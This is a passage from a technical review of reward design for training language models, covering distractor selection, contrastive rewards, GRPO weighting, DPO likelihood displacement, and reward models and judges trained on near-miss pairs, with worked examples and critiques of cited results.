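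The true number of mislabelled distractors is probably higher, because the check rejects only candidates that mean exactly the same as the correct answer. Under its instructions, a candidate passes if it differs at all in specificity, certainty or scope. For the coat question, it would reject "one hundred dollars" but pass "between $90 and $110", which is also true. A second drug that treats the same disease equally well would pass for the same reason.

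A mislabelled distractor makes the reward for sound reasoning depend on luck in a multiple-choice question, and it weakens the signal in a target contrast. Suppose the distractors for the coat question are $96 and "one hundred dollars", and the scoring model always gives "one hundred dollars" a third of the probability it gives $100. With $96 alone, the specific completion from earlier had a margin of 2.48 and the vague one had 0.07. With both distractors, the margins are 1.79 and 0.58. The difference between the completions has halved because the probability of the equivalent answer rises and falls with that of the reference, so it doesn't help tell the completions apart.

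Research on document search has dealt with this problem for longer. Search models learn from documents marked as irrelevant, called negatives, and the hardest of these are often relevant documents that nobody labelled. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, warns that training on these mislabelled documents punishes correct predictions. It reports that one search model's score on a standard set of questions rose from 81.9 to 84.1 after such errors were dealt with. The usual remedy is to have a slower, more accurate model re-examine the hard negatives. *ARHN* (2026) also describes methods that discard negatives too similar to the right document. Hard pairs for training reward models can be mislabelled in the same way.

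A wrong reference answer does more harm in a multiple-choice question than in an open one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers that the policy can produce from those it can't. On an open question, if the policy never produces the wrong reference answer, every completion scores zero, which wastes the question but doesn't reward an error. In a multiple-choice question, the wrong reference answer is always among the options, so the policy can choose it and be rewarded.

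### A procedure for choosing distractors

These results suggest a procedure with four steps, although no one has tested all of it together.

1. **Sample the policy's errors.** Have the current policy answer each question a dozen or more times without options, and collect the wrong answers, starting with those that recur. For the coat question these might be $96 and also $64, which comes from taking off another 20%. If the policy makes too few mistakes, ask a generator for more candidates. Then rewrite them to match the reference in length and form. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which trains a model on video questions, keeps option lengths within 10 to 15% of one another. It also drops questions that a model can confidently answer without the video.

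2. **Filter out correct answers.** Ordinary code can compare numbers and formulas. For other answers, ask a strong model whether each candidate could be accepted as correct, which is a broader test than whether it means the same as the reference. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to a question, and the candidates can be compared with such a list. If a strong model repeatedly chooses the same distractor, a person should check both it and the reference.

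3. **Measure strength.** Show the policy the reference and the remaining candidates in random order, and count how often it chooses each one. Dividing by the number of attempts, and not by the number of wrong answers, avoids the problem with IDC's measure. Eight attempts are too few to reject a candidate safely, since a distractor that the policy chooses 10% of the time has a 43% chance of never appearing. With 32 attempts, the chance falls to 3%. In a target contrast, compute the candidates' fit scores for a sample of completions instead, and drop any candidate whose score barely changes from one completion to the next.

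4. **Refresh the distractors as the policy improves.** A distractor that misled the policy at the start may be trivial later. Guo and colleagues curated theirs once, before training, so they don't show how much refreshing helps. A reasonable trigger is a rise in the share of questions on which every completion gets full reward, and only those questions need new distractors. Repeat the check for correct answers each time. As the policy makes fewer real mistakes, the distractors it still chooses are increasingly likely to be right.

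## Comparing a response with other responses to the same prompt

A response contrast avoids much of the work of finding good distractors, because the alternatives are other completions that the policy or its starting model has written for the same prompt. The designer still has to decide which completions to compare and how much weight to give each one.

### Subtracting the score of earlier responses

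In the 2024 method called "contrastive rewards", a response's score is its reward minus the average reward of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues used up to five of these starting-model responses per prompt and trained with PPO.

Shen and colleagues compared the method with ordinary PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 evaluated the responses, and people settled the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. On harmlessness prompts, the new method's win rate was 17.7 percentage points above its loss rate. This lead was 28.0 points for summaries and 6.1 points on a separate safety dataset. The paper lists both 23.0 and 18.5 for helpfulness, but the 23.0 appears with the same win, tie and loss rates as an unrelated comparison, so it is probably a copying error. The samples were small, and with 100 prompts a lead of 18.5 points has a standard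 error of about 9. The lead shrank to about 3 points for both helpfulness and summaries when the method used one baseline response instead of five.

They also trained a Mistral-7B model and tested it with prompts designed to extract dangerous answers. The attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% after ordinary PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the two models scored nearly the same, 6.90 and 6.88 out of 10.

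Shen and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline makes training more robust to the reward model's mistakes. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the expected contrastive reward shrinks as the reward model's error rates rise, so prompts it scores unreliably have less influence. But ordinary rewards also give those prompts less influence. If the reward model accepts 10% of bad responses and rejects 20% of good ones, a good response gets 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.1. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the 0.7 gap between them.

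A more convincing explanation is that the baseline reduces noise by removing differences in difficulty between prompts. Rescaling may also have contributed. Subtraction makes the rewards smaller, so Shen and colleagues multiply them by the ratio of the average original reward to the average contrastive reward. If these averages are 2 and 0.5, the multiplier is 4, and a difference between two responses counts four times as much relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

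Under GRPO, subtracting the baseline would not by itself change the advantages, because the baseline is the same for every response to a prompt. The table shows the GRPO advantages under three rewards for three responses to the coat question: the specific completion, the vague one, and the one that adds 20% of $80 back on.

| Completion | ln p($100) | ln p($100) minus a baseline for the prompt | Margin over $96 |
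|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | +1.01 | +1.01 | +1.20 |
| Vague | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Adds the 20% back on | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.25 |

Subtracting the distractor's score, which differs between completions, takes away nearly all the credit for vagueness.

### How GRPO weights right and wrong completions

GRPO also contrasts a prompt's right completions with its wrong ones. Mroueh shows that if a fraction p of the completions are right, GRPO gives each right one a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one a weight of −√(p/(1 − p)). These weights are 2 and −0.5 at a pass rate of 0.2, and 0.5 and −2 at a pass rate of 0.8. GRPO therefore gives more weight to each rare success on a hard prompt and to each rare failure on an easy one.

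The contributions of the right and wrong completions always balance. At a pass rate of 0.2, the right completions contribute 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each group's contribution is highest, at 0.5, when half the completions are right, and falls to 0.1 when only 1% are.

Mroueh also analyses repeated rounds of training, assuming that each round finds the best possible policy given a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The pass rate then approaches a fixed value above its starting value. With a starting pass rate of 20% and a penalty weight of 1, the formula gives a pass rate of 75% after one round, which then settles at about 68%.

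Within a group, every wrong completion has the same weight. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) objects that this treats a mistake the policy is very likely to make the same as one it would hardly ever repeat. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a policy that often makes the $96 mistake will also write several completions containing it, and each of them counts. A second objection is that GRPO measures progress by how much each token's probability has changed since the completions were sampled, so the gap it maximises can widen while a wrong completion remains more probable than a right one.

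The proposed alternative, ConSPO, scores a completion by its average log-probability per token, s. For each right completion, it maximises the logarithm of a candidate share, with the group's wrong completions as distractors:

ln [e^((s⁺ − m)/τ) / (e^((s⁺ − m)/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

The sum runs over the wrong completions. The temperature τ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes between scores, and m is a small margin that grows early in training. Training raises a right completion's score more strongly when it is close to the scores of the wrong ones, and it lowers the scores of likelier wrong completions more.

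ConSPO raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics tests to 44.4%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO and 42.8% for the best of six other methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 57.5%, compared with 55.1% for GRPO. All scores are from each method's best checkpoint.

Penalizing likely mistakes more heavily probably doesn't explain the gain. The experiments use a temperature of 10. At that temperature, if one wrong completion's tokens are on average 1.65 times as likely as another's, it gets only 5% more weight. A lower temperature would increase the difference, but the paper reports that performance suffers when the temperature is too low.

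At a temperature of 10, ConSPO mostly changes the balance between prompts, giving hard prompts more influence. With one right completion in eight, the total push on the right completions is about 0.88, compared with 0.33 under GRPO. With seven right, it is about 0.50, compared with 0.33 again under GRPO. Replacing ConSPO's objective with GRPO's plain difference lowered the average from 44.4% to 42.7%, but this also restored GRPO's balance between prompts, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Removing the handicap lowered the average by 0.3 points, which is probably noise, since the handicap never exceeds 0.01 and the formula divides it by 10.

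### Giving more credit to the tokens that matter

GRPO also gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so in a correct solution to the coat question, "divide by 0.8" gets no more credit than "so we have". *CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a right and a wrong answer to tell such tokens apart.

After the policy has written a completion, the training code runs the same model over it twice more, once with the correct answer, $100, in the prompt and once with the final answer of a failed completion from the same group, such as $96. Heakl and colleagues call the model with either prompt a *teacher*. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a token under the teachers with the correct and wrong answers, the token's weight is P⁺/P⁻ in a correct completion and P⁻/P⁺ in a wrong one. The code limits this weight to between 0.5 and 1.5, then averages it with 1, so at the start of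 training a token's advantage can change by at most a quarter.

Suppose the correct-answer teacher gives "0.8" a probability of 0.6 and the wrong-answer teacher gives it 0.2. The ratio of 3 exceeds the limit, so the token gets 1.25 times the usual credit. If both teachers give the token "so" a probability of 0.4, its credit stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the ratio P⁺/P⁻ equals how much the token raises the log-probability of the right answer minus how much it raises that of the wrong one. This is CPMI applied to a single token, although a real model follows Bayes' rule only approximately.

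The teachers can adjust the size of an advantage but never its sign, which depends only on whether the completion was correct. This restriction appears important. Two methods that train the policy to match all of a correct-answer teacher's predictions left a 2-billion-parameter model at 35.0% and 35.7%, below its untrained score of 39.7%. Heakl and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy learning spurious links between questions and answers that it won't see at test time.

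The experiments used two models trained on 3,000 geometry problems, with accuracy averaged over five visual reasoning tests. RLSD, which CEPO extends, compares the correct-answer teacher with the policy itself and does not use a wrong answer.

| Method | 2-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 57.4% |
| RLSD | 41.0% | 58.5% |
| CEPO | 43.4% | 60.6% |

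The paper gives RLSD's average on the smaller model as 40.05%, but the five scores average 41.0%. GRPO took six hours, and CEPO took 36 minutes longer.

The comparison is uneven because CEPO used a learning rate five times that of the other methods. With only 50 training steps, that alone might account for much of the gain. The teachers' influence also falls to zero by step 25, so the second half of the run is ordinary GRPO at the higher rate. There is some evidence that the contrast helps, though, because accuracy fell when Heakl and colleagues tightened the limit on token weights until the method was almost the same as GRPO.

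Showing the teachers answers worked better than showing them whole solutions. The smaller model reached 42.0% when one prompt contained a full correct completion and the other a full wrong one. Replacing the correct completion with the reference answer gave 42.7%, and shortening the wrong one to its final answer gave the best result, 43.4%. Using only the beginnings or ends of completions gave lower accuracy than GRPO.

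### What plausible wrong responses add

The experiments so far use whatever wrong completions the policy produces. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested directly whether models learn more from plausible wrong answers. They trained two copies of a model, one on correct answers to questions and the other on wrong answers. Their combined model, Likra, scores each answer by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus that under the second, and picks the highest-scoring answer.

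On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B was right 60.0% of the time before training and 66.3% after training on correct answers alone. Likra reached 81.2%. Most of the improvement came suddenly, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than 1 point. Likra did about as well when the first copy had no training on correct answers.

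Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was "salt water", one of the question's options. An irrelevant answer came from another science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Near misses worked best, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70%.

Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers taught it to separate true statements from plausible false ones. Training on correct answers hardly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers gave plausible wrong answers a much higher likelihood and correct answers a lower one, although it had never seen a correct answer in training. This copy may also have learned what the test's wrong options look like. That can't explain the gain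 from unrelated answers, but it might explain some of the advantage of near misses. Hiding the questions at test time would show how much. Likra can't easily generate text, so these results are about choosing among given answers.

To improve a model's own writing, researchers can use wrong responses in *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The loss for each pair is

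−ln σ(β × [change in ln p(preferred) − change in ln p(rejected)])

Both changes are relative to a frozen copy of the starting policy, σ is the S-shaped curve from the candidate share, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, train a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write convincing wrong solutions, which serve as the rejected responses in DPO. They use GRPO with a reversed reward. A badly formatted solution gets −1. A correct solution gets only a small reward for the quality of its reasoning. A well-formatted wrong solution gets 1, plus bonuses from a reward model and a judge for how good the reasoning looks. In one example, the reward model gave 3.34 to such a solution, 3.21 to a correct one and −3.13 to an ordinary wrong one. They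 had trained the generator to raise this score, so it doesn't prove that the solution would convince anyone else.

Di and colleagues used these solutions on three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
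|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 45.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| RL, then imitation of wrong solutions | 43.3% | 36.4% | 26.8% |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary sampled errors | 44.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| RL, then DPO with errors from a generator trained on a judge's ratings | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| RL, then DPO with plausible errors | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.3% |

These averages are higher than the paper's because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight. Plausible errors were the only kind that helped all three models, but the gains over reinforcement learning alone were just 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, more than the average gain for any of the three models. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 11.0% to 14.7%, or about one more problem out of 30.

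When Di and colleagues applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning first, using plausible errors as the rejected answers raised its average on the five mathematics tests from 33.3% to 34.5%. When they stopped requiring the generator's answers to be wrong, the average fell to 27.0%, presumably because DPO was now training the model to reject many correct solutions mislabelled as distractors.

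### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 10. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the preferred response is now about a seventh as likely as before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. It resembles the problem with completion C earlier, which had a high margin because $96 had become even less likely than $100.

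The lost probability sometimes goes to a response with the same meaning, which does no harm, but it can also go to one with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

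The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe request and trained models with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were already refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

Similar pairs make this worse because of how a model chooses words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a vector, and has another vector for every word it could write next. To score a word, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common.

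In an invented example, each word has two numbers, the first measuring how negative it is and the second how emphatic. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−0.2, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. "No" rises by 1.04 relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises by 0.4 relative to "No". Enough of these steps would make "Yes" more likely than "No".

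For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's vectors at each position in a response. To get what they call the CHES score, they take the dot product of the preferred and rejected responses' sums, then subtract the dot product of the preferred sum with itself. In tests on three models, groups of training pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the likelihood of the preferred response. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall. Using a plausible wrong solution as the rejected response in DPO therefore doesn't necessarily make the correct solution much less likely, even if the two share most of their wording.

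Displacement is a particular concern in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that few responses to a reasoning problem are correct, and that earlier studies found DPO tends to lower performance on such problems. When a correct solution becomes less likely, most of the lost probability will go to wrong ones.

Several proposed fixes change the loss. The simplest adds a term that rewards the preferred response's log-probability, much as adding the reference's log-probability to the margin put completion C back in last place. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that read images, acts mostly on the rejected response so that the preferred one's probability stays fairly steady. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term that limits their effect.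 *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how DPO measures the policy's distance from its frozen copy.

Another approach is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The refusal rate then rose instead of falling, and it rose more than when they added the preferred response's log-probability to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again.

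Discarding so many pairs wastes data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on clear pairs with DPO, then uses only the preferred responses from close pairs, as examples to imitate. A pair counts as close if a language model rates the two responses nearly equally, which is not the same as having a high CHES score. Treating about the closest tenth of the pairs this way raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 to 14.4%, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Treating half the pairs this way gave a win rate of 3.8% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as before any preference training.

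## Training reward models and judges on near-miss pairs

Reward models and judges can learn from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO. They learn little when the worse completion is obviously bad, and more when it is a near miss, meaning plausible but wrong. However, people and judges also mislabel near misses more often.

### How much a pair counts in training

Most reward models train on the Bradley–Terry loss, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, write as

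−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score for a completion, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in DPO. Training widens the gap between the two scores, weighting each pair by σ(−gap).

For the coat question, a reward model might score the solution that divides by 0.8 four points above one that answers "Tuesday". That pair has a weight of 0.018. If the rejected solution instead adds 20% of $80 back on, and the gap is 0.2, the weight is 0.45, which is 25 times as large.

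A wrong label trains the reward model in the wrong direction. Suppose the model correctly scores the $100 solution 2 points above the $96 solution, but someone has labelled the $96 solution as better. The gap in the loss is then −2, so the pair gets a weight of 0.88 in the wrong direction. It takes about two correctly labelled pairs with a gap of 0.2 to cancel this. A wrong label on an easy pair would do even more damage, but people rarely mislabel easy pairs. As with strong distractors, a search for difficult pairs will also collect mislabelled ones.

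Wrong labels also limit how far apart the scores can get. If a fraction e of similar pairs have reversed labels, the gradients from the correct and reversed labels cancel when the score gap reaches ln[(1 − e)/e]. This gap is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.85 when 30% are.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the reward model without changing the pairs. They added a second loss that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match two randomly altered internal representations of the same response and distinguish them from those of other responses. Average accuracy on four preference datasets rose from 64.8% to between 65.5% and 65.9%, depending on the version of the method. More recent methods have focused on finding better pairs.

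### Natural errors, rule-based edits and minimal edits

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines near misses from three sources in Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs for testing judges. Each completion is a *trajectory*, a record of an AI agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the results.

About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by several models at the same tasks. These attempts contain realistic mistakes, but any two usually differ in many ways. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer the stronger model's style without learning to recognise the mistake.

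Rule-based edits introduce a known error, such as dropping one of the user's constraints, altering a budget figure or repeating a failed tool call. The rules cover only mistakes their designer thought of. Edits can also leave clues. If a program changes 0.8 to 0.2 in a solution to the coat question but leaves the final answer at $100, a judge can spot the faulty arithmetic without understanding discounts. Wang and colleagues discard edits that accidentally contradict the recorded tool results, change the user's request or make the trajectory stand out by its length or formatting.

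For minimal edits, GPT-5 takes a high-scoring trajectory and makes one aspect of the agent's messages worse, for instance by ignoring an updated constraint. The tool calls and results stay the same, so the two trajectories are very similar in style. This method can't produce mistakes in the tool calls, and a reward model trained on many such edits might learn to recognise GPT-5's wording.

Judges scored every trajectory, and a separate check directly compared the two trajectories in each pair. In an audit of 291 pairs, two people independently chose the better trajectory. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests but 0.71 for planning, where the differences are subtler.

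In six of the benchmark's seven groups, the average lengths of the preferred and rejected trajectories differ by about 5% at most, so length is little help in telling them apart. In the 51 safety pairs, however, the rejected trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the preferred ones 1,219, so a judge that favours short trajectories may have an advantage.

The most accurate judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% over the seven groups, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen-Plus also wrote some of the trajectories, which may have affected its result. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores each trajectory separately averaged 69.21%. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was right on 84.8% of the safety pairs but only 45.8% of the hardest planning pairs. Typical mistakes included favouring an agent for making unnecessary tool calls or for repeating a failed call without changing anything. Several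 judges did worse than chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens.

### Using later steps as wrong answers

Near misses can also be made from correct solutions. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use such near misses to train reward models that score individual reasoning steps, the kind of model CPMI produces labels for. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. They attribute this partly to its training data, since 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a widely used dataset, are correct.

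PRISM applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of possible next steps in the same partial solution. Existing labels gave about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong at an earlier point. After "$80 is 80% of the old price", the correct next step might be "divide $80 by 0.8", and the rejected step might be "so the coat cost $100". This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

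The rejected step in that example is true, and a capable solver could reasonably skip straight to it, so the pair teaches the order of steps more than their correctness. The results on PRMBench fit this. The largest gain was 11.0 points on circular reasoning, followed by 4.7 points on missing prerequisites. The score for steps that contradict each other rose by only 0.1 points.

Agrawal and colleagues discarded pairs that the starting model ranked the wrong way round and trained on about 132,000 of the rest, starting with the easiest. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes cases where the model actually prefers a wrong step, the mistakes training is supposed to correct.

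| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairs from existing labels | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Larger dataset, each step scored separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The extra data helped little when the model learned to score each step separately, so the comparison within pairs seems to matter. A stricter threshold for accepting steps would also have reduced false acceptances, but PRISM had the better trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections over a range of thresholds.

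On ProcessBench, PRISM caught more errors but also wrongly flagged more correct solutions. Its scores on the four parts of the test changed little, by −1.9 to +0.6 points.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. If a judge never accepts a wrong solution, sampling more solutions will eventually produce a correct one that it accepts. More sampling doesn't get rid of the wrong solutions that a less strict judge accepts. Suppose 20% of solutions are correct and the judge misjudges whole solutions at the rates the table gives for steps. Then 26% of the solutions accepted by the starting model would be correct, compared with 32% for PRISM. PRISM's figure would be 35% if it rejected no correct solutions, so false rejections also matter once a judge accepts some wrong ones.

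PRISM gave mixed results as a reward for GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 42.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, after training with PRISM, compared with 31.2% after training with the starting reward model. Training with PRISM also led to higher scores on two other tests and slightly lower scores on two more, while both versions scored zero on another. The comparison doesn't include the untrained policy, so it doesn't show how much either reward model helped.

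### Corrupting an expert's solution

A reward model trained with expert solutions as good examples and the policy's own attempts as bad ones may learn only to recognise the expert's style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by including both styles in both sets of examples. The good examples are expert solutions and policy solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The bad ones are policy solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors. Since the corrupted solutions keep the expert's style, the model can't identify the good examples by style alone.

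A reward model learns from these examples while the policy trains against it with GRPO. Fanconi and colleagues compared this method with training models to imitate the expert solutions, using three base models and three datasets. The learned reward did better in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy on GSM8K with the learned reward and 70.1% with imitation. The reward model also improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points when it chose among finished solutions, and it located reasoning errors with up to 86.1% accuracy.

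The seven wins count only the best of three versions for each combination, and the choice of version matters a lot. On GSM8K, the 85.8% came from a version that learned from a score at the end of each solution, while a version that learned from a score at every token reached only 38.4%.

Sorting the policy's solutions by final answer uses the same information as an exact-match reward, so beating imitation doesn't show that the learned reward is better than ordinary RLVR. The method also shares RLVR's problem with spurious rewards.

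### POLAR and resemblance to a reference

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, make authorship the training task. Their method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. One model continues a passage twice, producing A₁ and A₂, and another model continues the same passage to produce B. The pretraining loss is

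−ln σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

where r scores how well the second text matches the first, given the passage. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with "by the same author" in place of "preferred", so nobody has to judge quality. Dou and colleagues could therefore use 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models and training checkpoints for their 7-billion-parameter version.

POLAR's fine-tuning stage uses 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people ranked. The best response serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. When POLAR later trains a policy, it compares each completion with a reference response from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

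On preference tests, POLAR-7B was on average 5.8 points more accurate than WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters. RLHF with POLAR-7B raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 tests from 47.4% to 56.3%, while RLHF with WorldPM raised it to 49.6%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average rose from 64.5% to 70.5% with POLAR-7B and to 67.2% with WorldPM.

The reference responses explain only part of this. With InternLM3-8B as the policy, an ordinary reward model fine-tuned on the same human rankings raised the average from 56.5% to 59.7%. Giving the reward model the reference responses raised it to 60.8%, and adding the pretraining raised it to 63.2%. Training the policy to imitate the reference responses left the average at 56.4%.

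Pretraining alone seems to teach the reward model mostly about authorship. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter version chose the better response 66.3% of the time, but a general measure of similarity to the reference did almost as well, at 65.5%. Similarity is a useful clue to quality here because the reference is the best of the three responses. Fine-tuning on human rankings raised the model's accuracy to 74.0%.

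The fine-tuned model's scores depend on both an answer's quality and its resemblance to the reference answer. Dou and colleagues give examples for the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A copy of the reference answer scored 0.69, a correct answer in slightly different words scored −1.34, and a correct answer that first went through the letters scored −6.48. Changing the 3 to a 2 in the reference answer lowered its score to −9.52, so the model doesn't just compare wording. But the answer that went through the letters scored 5.1 points below the reworded one and only 3.0 points above the wrong one, so a policy could gain more by matching the reference's form than by getting the answer right.

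A direct test would compare a good response from another model with a poor response from the model that wrote the reference. If the reward model often scored the poor response higher, authorship would be affecting its scores more than quality.

### RARO and a critic that learns with the policy

In RARO, the policy keeps producing new near misses as it improves, so nobody has to refresh them. The method, from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model answers a question. As the *critic*, it receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer and tries to pick the expert's. The critic earns a reward when it picks correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer. As the policy improves, its answers become harder to tell from the expert's.

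The critic can also declare a tie, which earns both roles a partial reward. In the setting that worked best on mathematics, the critic earned 1 for a correct pick, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie unless its pick has more than a 55% chance of being correct. Without this option, a critic given two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy would receive a random reward.

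Cai and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), mathematics problems (DeepMath) and poetry. The table gives accuracy for the first two and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to an expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitating expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
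| Probability of the expert's answer as the reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO clearly beat a reference-only reward based on answer probabilities. It came close to the right-or-wrong reward on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, but fell further behind it on DeepMath, where checking an answer can require solving the problem.

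Training a critic and a policy against each other can be unstable. Cai and colleagues found that the policy cycled through a few strategies for fooling the critic, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. To prevent this, they drew half of the critic's training examples from the policy's past answers. Without these past answers, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. It fell to 36.9% when the critic evaluated one answer at a time and to 38.6% without the tie option, although the last difference is small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. In the poetry experiment, the critic's and policy's rewards still rose and fell repeatedly during training, as did the policy's score on held-out prompts. On Countdown, RARO also needed more training steps than training with a right-or-wrong reward.

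Like POLAR's pretraining, this method trains a model to recognise who wrote an answer. If the policy's answer is as good as the expert's, the critic still earns its highest reward by finding some way to tell them apart. Such answers are in effect mislabelled, and they become more common as the policy improves. On DeepMath, the trained policy with 7 billion parameters answered more than half of the questions correctly. The tie option reduces the harm, but it can't reward a policy for surpassing the expert. If the critic recognises that the better answer came from the policy, it still earns the most by picking the expert's answer.

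### Accurate judges and useful rewards

A judge's accuracy on near-miss pairs seems to predict how well it chooses among finished attempts. Wang and colleagues sampled four attempts per task from an agent on a separate tool-use test and had five judges pick the best. Random choices scored 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus, the most accurate of the five on Plan-RewardBench, scored 55.1. Two judges that were about 66.5% accurate scored 52.1 and 52.4, and one whose accuracy was barely above chance scored 49.4.

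A reward model's accuracy on preference tests does not reliably predict how useful it will be in training. The 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter POLAR reward models were about equally accurate on these tests, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.7% after training with the smaller one and 56.3% after training with the larger.

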